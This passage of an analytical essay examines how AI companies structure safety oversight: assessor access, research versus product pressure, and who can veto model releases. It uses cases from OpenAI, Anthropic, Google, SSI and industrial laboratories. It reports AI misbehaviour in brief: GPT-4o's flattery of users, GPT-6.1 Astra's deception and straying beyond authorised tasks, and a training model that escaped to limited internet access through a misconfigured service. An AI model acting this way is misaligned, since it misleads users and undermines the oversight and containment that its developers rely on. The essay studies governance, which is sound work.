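Conversation with employees is the hardest kind of access to cover in an outside assessor's contract. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Terms quoted by thezvi also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter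 because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments.

Von Arx's objection points to a weakness in written guarantees. A contract can list models, datasets and documents, but an insider often learns of a problem by accident, for example from a colleague's message complaining that last night's run did something strange, and an outsider wouldn't know to request that message.

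Google could solve the access problem more easily than OpenAI can, because its responsibility staff are still Google employees and leaks to competitors are much less of a concern inside one company. Google could let the unit read the Gemini team's messages and training logs and attend its planning meetings without changing anyone's manager. The need for access is therefore a good reason to seat safety staff with researchers, but a weaker reason to give them the same manager.

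If the head of Gemini development has the final say on what the unit may see, the team being examined can limit the examination. Only Pichai manages both sides, and he is unlikely to spend time on a request for log files. A workable guarantee would make access the default, set a short deadline for any refusal and keep a record of refusals, much as Transluce plans to do in public. Otherwise the unit would have to negotiate each request. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, after Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

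A shared manager can also assign engineers' time to safety work, which an access rule cannot do. Shah's team needs other people's time to build a safety feature into Gemini, and a manager above both groups can tell the Gemini engineers to spend a week on it. An evaluator in another division may have every log file and still have to ask for that week as a favour.

### Early advice is different from a right to refuse

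Chen's statement promises safety staff a part in shaping decisions but doesn't mention the power to block them. Staff who join a project in its first month can still lose every argument about it, and may find it harder to object at the end to a model they helped build.

Shah's description of his team's work hints at a related difficulty. A safety team that succeeds by getting measures into production has a reason to propose ones that the product's developers will accept. A measure that takes little effort or compute to add to Gemini's training can go in quickly. Developers would resist one that made the model noticeably worse at writing code, however early the team proposed it, and after a few refusals researchers may stop proposing such measures.

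Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, studies the inner workings of models and will place researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. That is about as close to model development as an outsider can get, but Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also points out that none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

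Anthropic's staff got a problem with Claude Opus 4 fixed by restoring a dataset that everyone had meant to include. If the fix had been to abandon the training run, they would have needed either a manager willing to accept the loss or a written right to require that the run be abandoned.

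## Whether research should be kept away from product pressure

Researchers at AI companies face much the same pressure as safety staff. A product launch is close and its value is easy to measure, while a new way of training models may take years to work or never work. Some people in the industry therefore think companies should keep such research away from their products. Others want researchers and product engineers in one organisation, because each group knows things the other needs. Anthropic has put a separate team between its newest models and its main product organisation.

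### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) goes furthest in shielding research from product pressure. When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Hetzner (2024) noted that they did not explain how they would pay their bills or earn a return for their investors. On SSI's website, the founders also present the lack of product cycles as a safety measure. They plan to make their models more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they expect this to be easier without commercial deadlines. Without customers, SSI does not have to weigh a launch date against a bad test result.

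Sutskever also argued, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that SSI's rivals spend much of their computing power on answering customers' questions, assign many researchers to product features, and split what remains among many projects. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than those rivals. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose a large company has 100 units of computing power. It uses 60 to serve customers and 20 to build product features, and divides the last 20 among ten research projects, so each gets two. A laboratory with ten units and two ideas can give each idea five.

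Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that a company with so many kinds of work has to divide that money among them, leaving less for each. He also pointed out that researchers first demonstrated several of the field's main ideas on very little hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became standard only after people had confirmed it at larger and larger scales. A shielded laboratory may therefore find an idea with little hardware but still need a very large computer to show how useful it is.

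SSI reached that stage in 2026. In July NVIDIA invested in the company and agreed to supply machines that will increase its computing power about tenfold, according to the companies' announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". But in August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed estimates that some investors were pushing him to show progress toward a product, and one investor, Gavin Baker, said a first model was days away. In mid-November the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) still listed no model, product or paper from SSI. After more than two years, outsiders have almost no evidence for judging whether keeping SSI's research away from product pressure has improved it.

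Sutskever had become less sure of the plan by the time he spoke to Patel. He wanted people to see powerful AI in use, and he acknowledged that superintelligence might take a long time to build. He had also come to see a superintelligence as a very fast learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn each job. Such a system would have to learn by trial and error in the world, however long its makers had worked in private.

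Patel's strongest objection was about safety. He could not think of another field of engineering where people made something safer mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less and Linux has fewer bugs because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even SSI would release its system gradually and that the only question was what it would release first. This answers part of the objection, but a laboratory whose first release is very powerful gives up the chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

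### Researchers who left over products

In early 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees told the *Financial Times* that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, left that January. He wanted to study continual learning, which would let a model take in new information over time without forgetting what it already knows. According to The American Bazaar's summary of the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek put it more mildly, telling colleagues that he wanted to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI", according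 to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

The same report named two other people, whose cases are different. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. He was complaining about whether researchers could publish awkward conclusions, and a bigger budget would not have settled that. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so her move is weak evidence about whether research should be kept away from products.

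Tworek's case is the most useful because Pachocki, who refused him, was a scientist. When Tworek left, products were in Fidji Simo's division, so OpenAI had much of the separation that advocates of shielding research ask for. Product pressure still reached him through the way chips were divided within research. On the other hand, OpenAI had released o1 almost two years after ChatGPT, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers had managed to back at least one large and uncertain research project. Pachocki may also have refused because he thought continual learning was a worse bet than the alternatives, rather than because of commercial pressure.

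At Meta, Yann LeCun once varied how closely his researchers worked with product teams depending on the subject. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said they collaborated very closely in computer vision, where ideas went back and forth quickly. When a technology was more disruptive or had no obvious product, his researchers asked for a few years to work on it first.

According to Fortune (2025), former employees said that FAIR, the laboratory Yann LeCun founded, was "dying a slow death" because Meta put commercial AI teams ahead of long-term research. More than half the people who wrote the paper on the first Llama model left within months of publishing it. In 2025 Meta also had LeCun report to Alexandr Wang instead of Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025).

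LeCun explained his departure in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He considered Wang inexperienced in research and objected to taking direction from him. He said his researchers had offered Meta's product teams many new ideas, but the teams chose safe, proven ones, which he thinks is how a company falls behind. He also admitted that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its published results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests.

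Only some of LeCun's complaints support shielding research. Distance from the product side would help a researcher who dislikes taking orders, but a researcher who wants their ideas used needs closer ties to it. FAIR's independence may even have made its ideas easier to ignore, since no product manager's success depended on them. LeCun also disagreed with Meta about the science. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and his new company trains models on video and spatial data instead. Even a well-protected FAIR would have had to argue with a company that was betting on language models.

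### Putting researchers and products together

Google took its latest step toward a single organisation in August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai said publicly that the change would let Demis Hassabis concentrate on the shape of artificial general intelligence and on drug discovery. According to a Reuters source cited in Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*, senior leaders in Google Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini more directly toward products, and he had already worked with Cloud more closely than Hassabis had.

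Some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he put science ahead of near-term revenue. Three told Reuters that he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind, but his allies at Google denied this. Hassabis won one in 2024 for work on predicting the shapes of proteins.

The commercial reasoning makes sense given how Google sells AI. It bundles Gemini into Android, Search and its office software, and at its developer conference in May 2026 Pichai emphasised how cheap Gemini is to use. Engineers largely determine the cost of answering a question when they choose a model's size and design, long before a product manager sees the model. If Search needs a model to answer billions of queries cheaply, its designers have to know that early.

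DeepMind may lose its independence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that the engineers worried the August changes were breaking down the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent company, though Google disputes this.

Google's results do not settle whether research should be kept away from product pressure. The company briefly topped the AI rankings in 2025, but by August 2026 its best released model trailed those of several competitors. The Gemini app team sat inside DeepMind throughout, so that arrangement alone cannot explain both the success and the decline. Departures from Google also do not show that product pressure drives scientists away. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Both companies depend on product revenue even more than Google does. Engineers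 attributed the departures to rivals' generous offers, frustration over weak coding results and the chance to own shares before a stock-market listing.

OpenAI argues for combining research and product work so that its post-training staff can use feedback from products to improve training, as they are supposed to do. If a coding assistant keeps breaking a customer's tests, for example, a product engineer can only work around the fault, while a researcher may be able to correct it through training. The failed task can then be used to test the next model.

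User feedback can also mislead researchers, because people often like being agreed with. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it too readily flattered and agreed with users. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Researchers who train on customers' reactions need some other measure of whether an answer is good, and product staff are not the obvious people to supply it.

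### Anthropic's go-between

Anthropic keeps Labs, its unit for experimental products, apart from the main product organisation because it considers inventing a product to be different work from making one reliable. An engineer in Labs can abandon a prototype after two weeks, which isn't possible with a service that large businesses rely on. Daniela Amodei, the president, said that Labs gives the company "room to break the mold and explore".

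Besides Claude Code, Anthropic credits this approach with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, which had reached 100 million downloads a month. It also lists Cowork, which it had released only the day before. The list is weak evidence for the new structure because the successes came before the expansion, and Anthropic did not say how many experiments it had abandoned.

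Labs also helps late in the process, once a model exists. It can keep an unusual prototype going, but it does little for a scientist who wants two years and a lot of chips to try a new way of training models. That scientist still has to persuade whoever allocates computing power among research projects.

### Why refinement crowds out experiment

In 1991 the Stanford organisation theorist James March explained why a company may neglect long-term research even if nobody wants it to. His article "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" distinguishes exploration, which means searching, experimenting and taking risks, from exploitation, which means refining and using what the organisation already knows. The returns from exploitation come sooner, are more certain and are easier to trace to the people responsible.

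Suppose a company can fund one of two projects that cost the same. One will make a chatbot faster and bring in $100 million within a year. The other has a 5% chance of producing a new kind of model worth $10 billion in five years, so it is worth $500 million on average, before allowing for the wait. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will choose the faster chatbot every year. The company also gets better at making chatbots faster, which makes the next such project more attractive. March argued that favoring these projects is sensible in the short run but can ruin a company in the long run.

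He illustrated the problem with a computer simulation in which 50 members of an organisation held beliefs about 30 features of the world. Members gradually adopted the organisation's official beliefs, and the organisation revised those beliefs by learning from members who knew the world better than it did. When members adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed and the organisation stopped learning. It ended up knowing more when they adopted them slowly, because people with unusual but correct ideas kept those ideas long enough for the organisation to notice. Some staff turnover also helped when members learned fast, because newcomers brought in different beliefs.

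March's simulation gives a reason to protect researchers who disagree with the company's main bet. But in the model, protecting dissenters helped only because the organisation kept learning from them. The model also leaves out customers, rivals and limited budgets, so it can show how the problem arises but not how much a company should spend on exploration.

### Studies of distance and connection

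Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School studied this combination in ten companies. Their 1967 study covered six plastics manufacturers, and their book *Organization and Environment*, published the same year, added two food companies and two container makers. They interviewed and surveyed 30 to 50 managers at each company. Departments differed in their goals, their formality, how people dealt with one another and how far ahead they looked. Research scientists thought in years, while production and sales staff thought in days or weeks. Lawrence and Lorsch called such differences "differentiation" and the quality of cooperation between departments "integration".

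They expected that departments that differed more would have more trouble cooperating, and this was generally true. But in plastics, where technology and products changed fast, the most successful companies had both very different departments and close cooperation. These companies had whole departments whose job was to connect research, sales and production. The effective go-betweens had an outlook between those of the specialists, gained influence through knowledge more than rank, and were rewarded for the success of the whole product. In the container industry, where little changed, the more successful company also had good cooperation, but its departments were much more alike and managers could coordinate them through the ordinary hierarchy.

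The finding fits Anthropic's Labs better than it fits SSI or a fully merged laboratory, but it rests on only ten companies. Lawrence and Lorsch judged performance largely by the preceding five years, so success may have funded good coordination instead of resulting from it. In 1973, Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey tested the survey scale used to measure how uncertain an industry is, and found it unreliable and poorly matched to other measures of volatility. That weakens the claim about fast-changing industries in particular, though most people would agree that plastics changed faster than containers in the 1960s.

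In "The Ambidextrous Organization" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries and sorted them into four organizational designs.

| Design | Attempts | Reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Work divided among the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team, inside the company but outside its existing hierarchy | 9 | None |
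| Independent team with little support from the main company | 4 | None |
| Separate unit whose head belongs to the same senior team as the heads of existing businesses | 15 | More than 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman called the last design ambidextrous. The new unit has its own staff, processes and culture but shares top management with the rest of the company. At Ciba Vision, a maker of contact lenses, the units developing new lenses had their own research, finance and marketing staff. Their heads all reported to the vice president for research and development, who knew the old business well, and the company began basing managers' bonuses mainly on its overall results. They also found that when companies switched to the ambidextrous design, the new product did substantially better in seven of eight cases.

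The gap between 90% and zero is probably too large to be true. The two researchers chose and classified the attempts themselves, and companies don't pick a design at random. A project with a determined chief executive behind it is more likely to get both its own unit and enough money to succeed. Some of the groups were also tiny. One had only seven attempts, so its 25% success rate means one or two successes. In 2010 Tushman, O'Reilly and three colleagues reported similar results in a more detailed study of 22 innovations in 13 business units, which supports the direction of the finding more than its size.

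Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's formal structure resembled O'Reilly and Tushman's ambidextrous design, with research and products in separate divisions under Altman. The complaints to the *Financial Times* about lost research resources came in the middle of that period. The design depends on senior managers spending time settling such conflicts, but Altman had said he could not run four companies.

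In a 2004 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman combined a survey of research managers at 71 large American companies with data on the companies' patents. Some companies ran research from a central laboratory with a central budget, some left it to each business division, and many did both. Argyres and Silverman measured the influence of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents, and the breadth of that influence by how many different technologies the citing patents covered. Companies with centralised research had more influence, across more fields.

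They argued that a division making printers gains little from a discovery that helps the camera division, so it won't pay for one, while a central budget can. But a patent that many other companies cite may have enriched mainly those companies. The data also covered only one point in time, so the study couldn't rule out that companies that already wanted ambitious research had chosen to centralise it. In 2020 Argyres, Luis Rios and Silverman followed companies that changed their structures and found that centralising control of research budgets led to better-connected networks of inventors, and to broader innovations afterwards. This makes it more plausible that control of the budget itself matters.

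### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

Bell Telephone Laboratories, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947, combined a central budget with strong links to factories. The telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, owned the laboratories. Local telephone companies in the AT&T system paid a fee, for many years a small percentage of their revenue, and part of it supported research. Western Electric paid for developing the equipment it would make. Because regulators tolerated AT&T's near-monopoly, the money arrived every year regardless of what researchers discovered. Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012) puts the staff in the late 1960s at about 15,000, of whom some 1,200 had doctorates. Most employees worked on development, and the research departments were a small part of the organisation.

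Mervin Kelly, who later became president of Bell Labs, described its system to the Royal Society in London in 1950. Researchers looked for new knowledge without having to promise a product. Development engineers designed equipment for manufacture. Systems engineers worked between the two groups. They knew what the researchers had found and what the telephone network needed, and they judged which ideas justified a development project. They resembled the go-betweens that Lawrence and Lorsch later found in the best plastics companies.

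Kelly also placed branch laboratories inside Western Electric's factories, so that Bell's designers worked beside the people who would make their devices. Jack Morton, who led the development of the transistor, had a rule that two groups should share either a building or a manager, but not both. He thought that if they shared neither, ideas would stop moving between them, and if they shared both, the demands of the factory would take over. The engineers at the branch laboratory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, belonged to Bell Labs but saw Western Electric's staff every day. Western Electric was making transistors there by 1951, less than four years after the invention.

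Bell's success depended partly on having one customer with well-understood needs. The telephone network always needed cheaper, more reliable switches and longer cables. When nobody knew what people wanted, the same system could produce failures such as the Picturephone, a video telephone that attracted few customers after AT&T launched it commercially in 1970.

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, thousands of miles from its copier business in the eastern United States. The distance helped at first. Gary Starkweather, an engineer at a Xerox laboratory near Rochester, New York, wanted to print computer output with a laser, but his manager opposed the idea. Starkweather moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer there within the year. In 1977 Xerox began selling a laser printer, the 9700, which became one of its most profitable products. The printer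 used the kind of machinery Xerox already made, the company's salespeople knew the customers, and Xerox could charge by the page, as it did for copies.

In 1973, PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, windows and a network connection. Xerox made well over a thousand for its own staff and for outside researchers but did not put it on general sale. Its commercial successor, the Star, arrived in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation, and an office needed several machines and a network to benefit. A few months later, IBM launched a far simpler personal computer for about a tenth of the price. Apple, whose engineers had seen PARC's work in 1979, later made graphical interfaces popular.

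Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander's *Fumbling the Future* (1988) described Xerox's handling of its research center, PARC, as a corporate failure. Michael Hiltzik argued in *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) that the laser printer alone repaid the cost of PARC many times over. In a 2002 study of PARC's spin-off companies, Henry Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom argued that the problem was Xerox's habit of judging each technology by how well it fitted the copier business, rather than the scientists or their distance from headquarters. Companies such as 3Com, which sold network equipment, and Adobe, which sold printing software, succeeded with PARC's ideas after finding other ways to make money from them.

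PARC's separation therefore helped its researchers invent things, but what became of an invention depended on whether a powerful part of Xerox wanted it. The copier business wanted a printer, while no equally powerful business at Xerox needed a personal computer. A laboratory can be free to pursue a new idea even if nobody in the company would gain by using it. LeCun's complaint about Meta's product teams is similar.

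### Where the comparison with industrial laboratories fails

An AI company's largest training run is both its most ambitious experiment and its next product, so the company cannot separate the two. At PARC, by contrast, Starkweather could show Xerox a laser printer while the company went on selling copiers. A separate AI research unit can still explore new training methods on small models, as SSI says it can, but someone eventually has to risk the main run on one of those methods, and that decision brings the researchers back into contact with the launch schedule.

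Releases also come much closer together than they did for Bell's systems engineers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, cancelled an upgraded version on September 28 and launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. That month it also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at about 40% below its predecessor's price, according to Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*. By late November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had new models again, the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

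This pace strengthens both sides of the argument. A price war rewards the refinement that March expected to crowd out experiments, so long-term researchers need more protection than they did at Bell. But a researcher who spends a year away from the main effort may return with a method that suits a model the company no longer uses. Morton could let a development project run for years because the telephone network it had to fit changed slowly.

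The greatest difference between AT&T and an AI company is that an AI company can move a chip from an experiment to answering customers within hours, while AT&T could not use a physicist's laboratory bench to connect more calls. Executives at an AI company can therefore see the lost sales or slower service that result from every long-term project, and they can reconsider the project each time demand rises. A separate research division does not prevent this if the chief executive divides one pool of chips between research and products, or if the chief scientist has to choose between the next model and a five-year project.

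Bell's fee suggests a better way to protect research than putting it in a separate building. The fee was a percentage of revenue, so research funding grew with the telephone business. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team did not grow with the company. A fixed share of each year's chips would, but it would also become more expensive to honour every year. AT&T could pass the cost on to telephone customers because it had a near-monopoly, whereas OpenAI's customers can switch to Claude or Gemini.

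## Who can stop a release

A guaranteed share of the chips would let researchers or evaluators do their own work, but they would still need the authority to stop a launch. A company's safety framework assigns that authority, so its wording may matter more than the company's organisation chart.

The table quotes the wording on who can stop a release from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and a Google responsibility report (2026).

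| Company | Who decides | Deciding words | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025; under revision since August 2026) | "OpenAI Leadership" | Leadership "can approve or reject" the advisers' recommendations | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | They "make the ultimate determination" | Normally hears afterwards; sometimes has to approve |
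| Google (2026) | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | The forum "approves model releases" | Some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council for AGI |

### From the risk report to the decision

Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks of its models, draft a Risk Report, and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The report and the criticism go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei and the officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will deploy or develop next.

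The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the directors, normally see the report after that decision. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that rival models already pose. An extra check is sensible here because any company can make that argument whenever a competitor has something comparable, and if they all accept it, the total risk keeps rising.

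The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls that level of ability a very high bar.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now commits to some safeguards itself and only recommends others for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. But the change makes a veto harder to defend. An officer who could once point to a missing safeguard now more often has to argue that the risks of a launch outweigh its benefits, which an executive who wants the launch can dispute more easily.

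Not every release gets a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and a model released in between needs its own analysis only if the company considers it significantly more capable than models whose risks it has already analysed. The responsible scaling officer still approves relevant launches. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The chief executive would probably prevail, although the officer's refusal to sign would leave a record for the directors.

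thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists these veto points among the commitments that matter most, but concludes that the whole policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time. A change needs the board's approval, in consultation with the trust. However, the founders can overrule the trust if they vote together with the employees, according to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing. Amodei is one of those founders.

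Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. The board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, and this authority was among the conditions Delaware's attorney general set when letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he could not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could have influence without using this power if executives hold back doubtful models because they expect a veto, but outsiders have no way of knowing whether this happens.

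In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not specify who chooses the cases the group sees.

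Google's release forum is part of the same laboratory that builds the models, while separate forums review applications. The new governance section in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds little. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. An evaluator who objects to a launch can hold it up if the forum needs consensus, but can only advise if the chair decides.

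At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a lightly redacted version. An employee who believes the company has broken the policy can bypass their manager and report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the responsible scaling officer or to an executive who does not work for the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one director must be among those who can receive it. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report and to update the board every quarter. This process does not cover disagreements about acceptable risk, such as when an evaluator thinks 3 successes in 20 attempts are too many and the chief executive thinks they are acceptable.

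At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has at least a share in the final decision on a release, wherever the safety staff sit in the organization. Their reporting line affects how much of their evidence reaches the chief executive, how soon, and in whose words.

### Ratings of companies' risk governance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria covering how companies find, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. They gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, quoted the passage behind each score, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. The governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who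 advises on and challenges them, audit, the board, risk culture and disclosure.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best governance practices found across the 12 would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other area. One possible reason, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that companies can copy governance from older industries but still have to invent ways of measuring AI risk. If so, companies could improve their governance sooner than their tests.

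The median score among the 12 companies for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each for mentioning a similar job without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

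The team scored companies' written commitments, not their practices, and checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good. A company that had a risk officer but never mentioned the job could score zero. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes the officer's duties well, but the score doesn't measure whether the officer has ever refused to approve a launch. The scores are also a year old, and since then Anthropic has rewritten its policy, Google has added its governance section, and OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* with a section on who is responsible for managing risk.

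### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. To show that they comply, these companies can sign the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety agree to assign four responsibilities. A board or one of its committees oversees the risk. Executives own the risk and may delegate daily work to the heads of research or product. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board independent assurance. This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed. Signatories also promise to give these people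 enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Under the Code's rule, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, could not serve as the monitoring executive, although the company's safety teams report up to him. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, might also have trouble qualifying. Anthropic has the same difficulty if Sam McCandlish is both its responsible scaling officer and its chief architect. Either company may have named someone else, but the Code requires this executive only to monitor the process and does not grant a veto over launches.

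California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, and how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively itself. The company decides whether to use an officer, a committee or some other arrangement for this governance. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report serious danger, and pass the reports on to officers and directors.

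A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as one. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, even though these lower the company's ratings, because a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise.

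### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had done well in the standard tests, and users had preferred it to the older version in trials. The evidence against launching was the opinion of some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, as OpenAI admitted in an account on May 2. According to a *New York Times* investigation that November, these testers included the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone.

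OpenAI launched anyway and later described this as the wrong call. It has not named the person who made the decision. Nobody had built a test for flattery, so those with doubts had no measurement to weigh against the favourable ones. The Preparedness Framework did not help them either, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

A different manager would probably not have made much difference to the testers. They needed a rule allowing their kind of evidence to stop a launch. OpenAI later promised one without changing who reported to whom, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release even when it could not measure them precisely.

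### GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's safety staff had the alignment test results that led the company to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the news, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, explained the decision publicly. Under the framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership, so most likely she advised against the launch and Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, agreed.

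The timing may have made it easier to agree to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 20 a research model in training exploited a badly configured network service to get limited internet access, which OpenAI's training systems are supposed to prevent. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the company's November account by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the halt began at once, OpenAI shelved Astra during it, when executives would have found it hard to dismiss a bad alignment result as theoretical.

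The company also gave up less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day. The case is therefore weak evidence that safety staff inside research would win a dispute over a model that a whole quarter's revenue depended on.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Its testers had used the model to find thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

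Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Its leaders chose to be more careful than the policy required. The company did not say which of them made the decision.

The testers still strongly influenced the outcome, because a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute. An executive can accept that evidence without trusting the evaluator's judgement, whereas OpenAI's executives would have had to trust the people who thought GPT-4o felt wrong. But by Anthropic's own account of what its policy required, Amodei could have approved a general release if he had judged the benefits to be greater. Restraint also brought Anthropic publicity and close relations with some of the world's largest software companies.

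### When a model never launches

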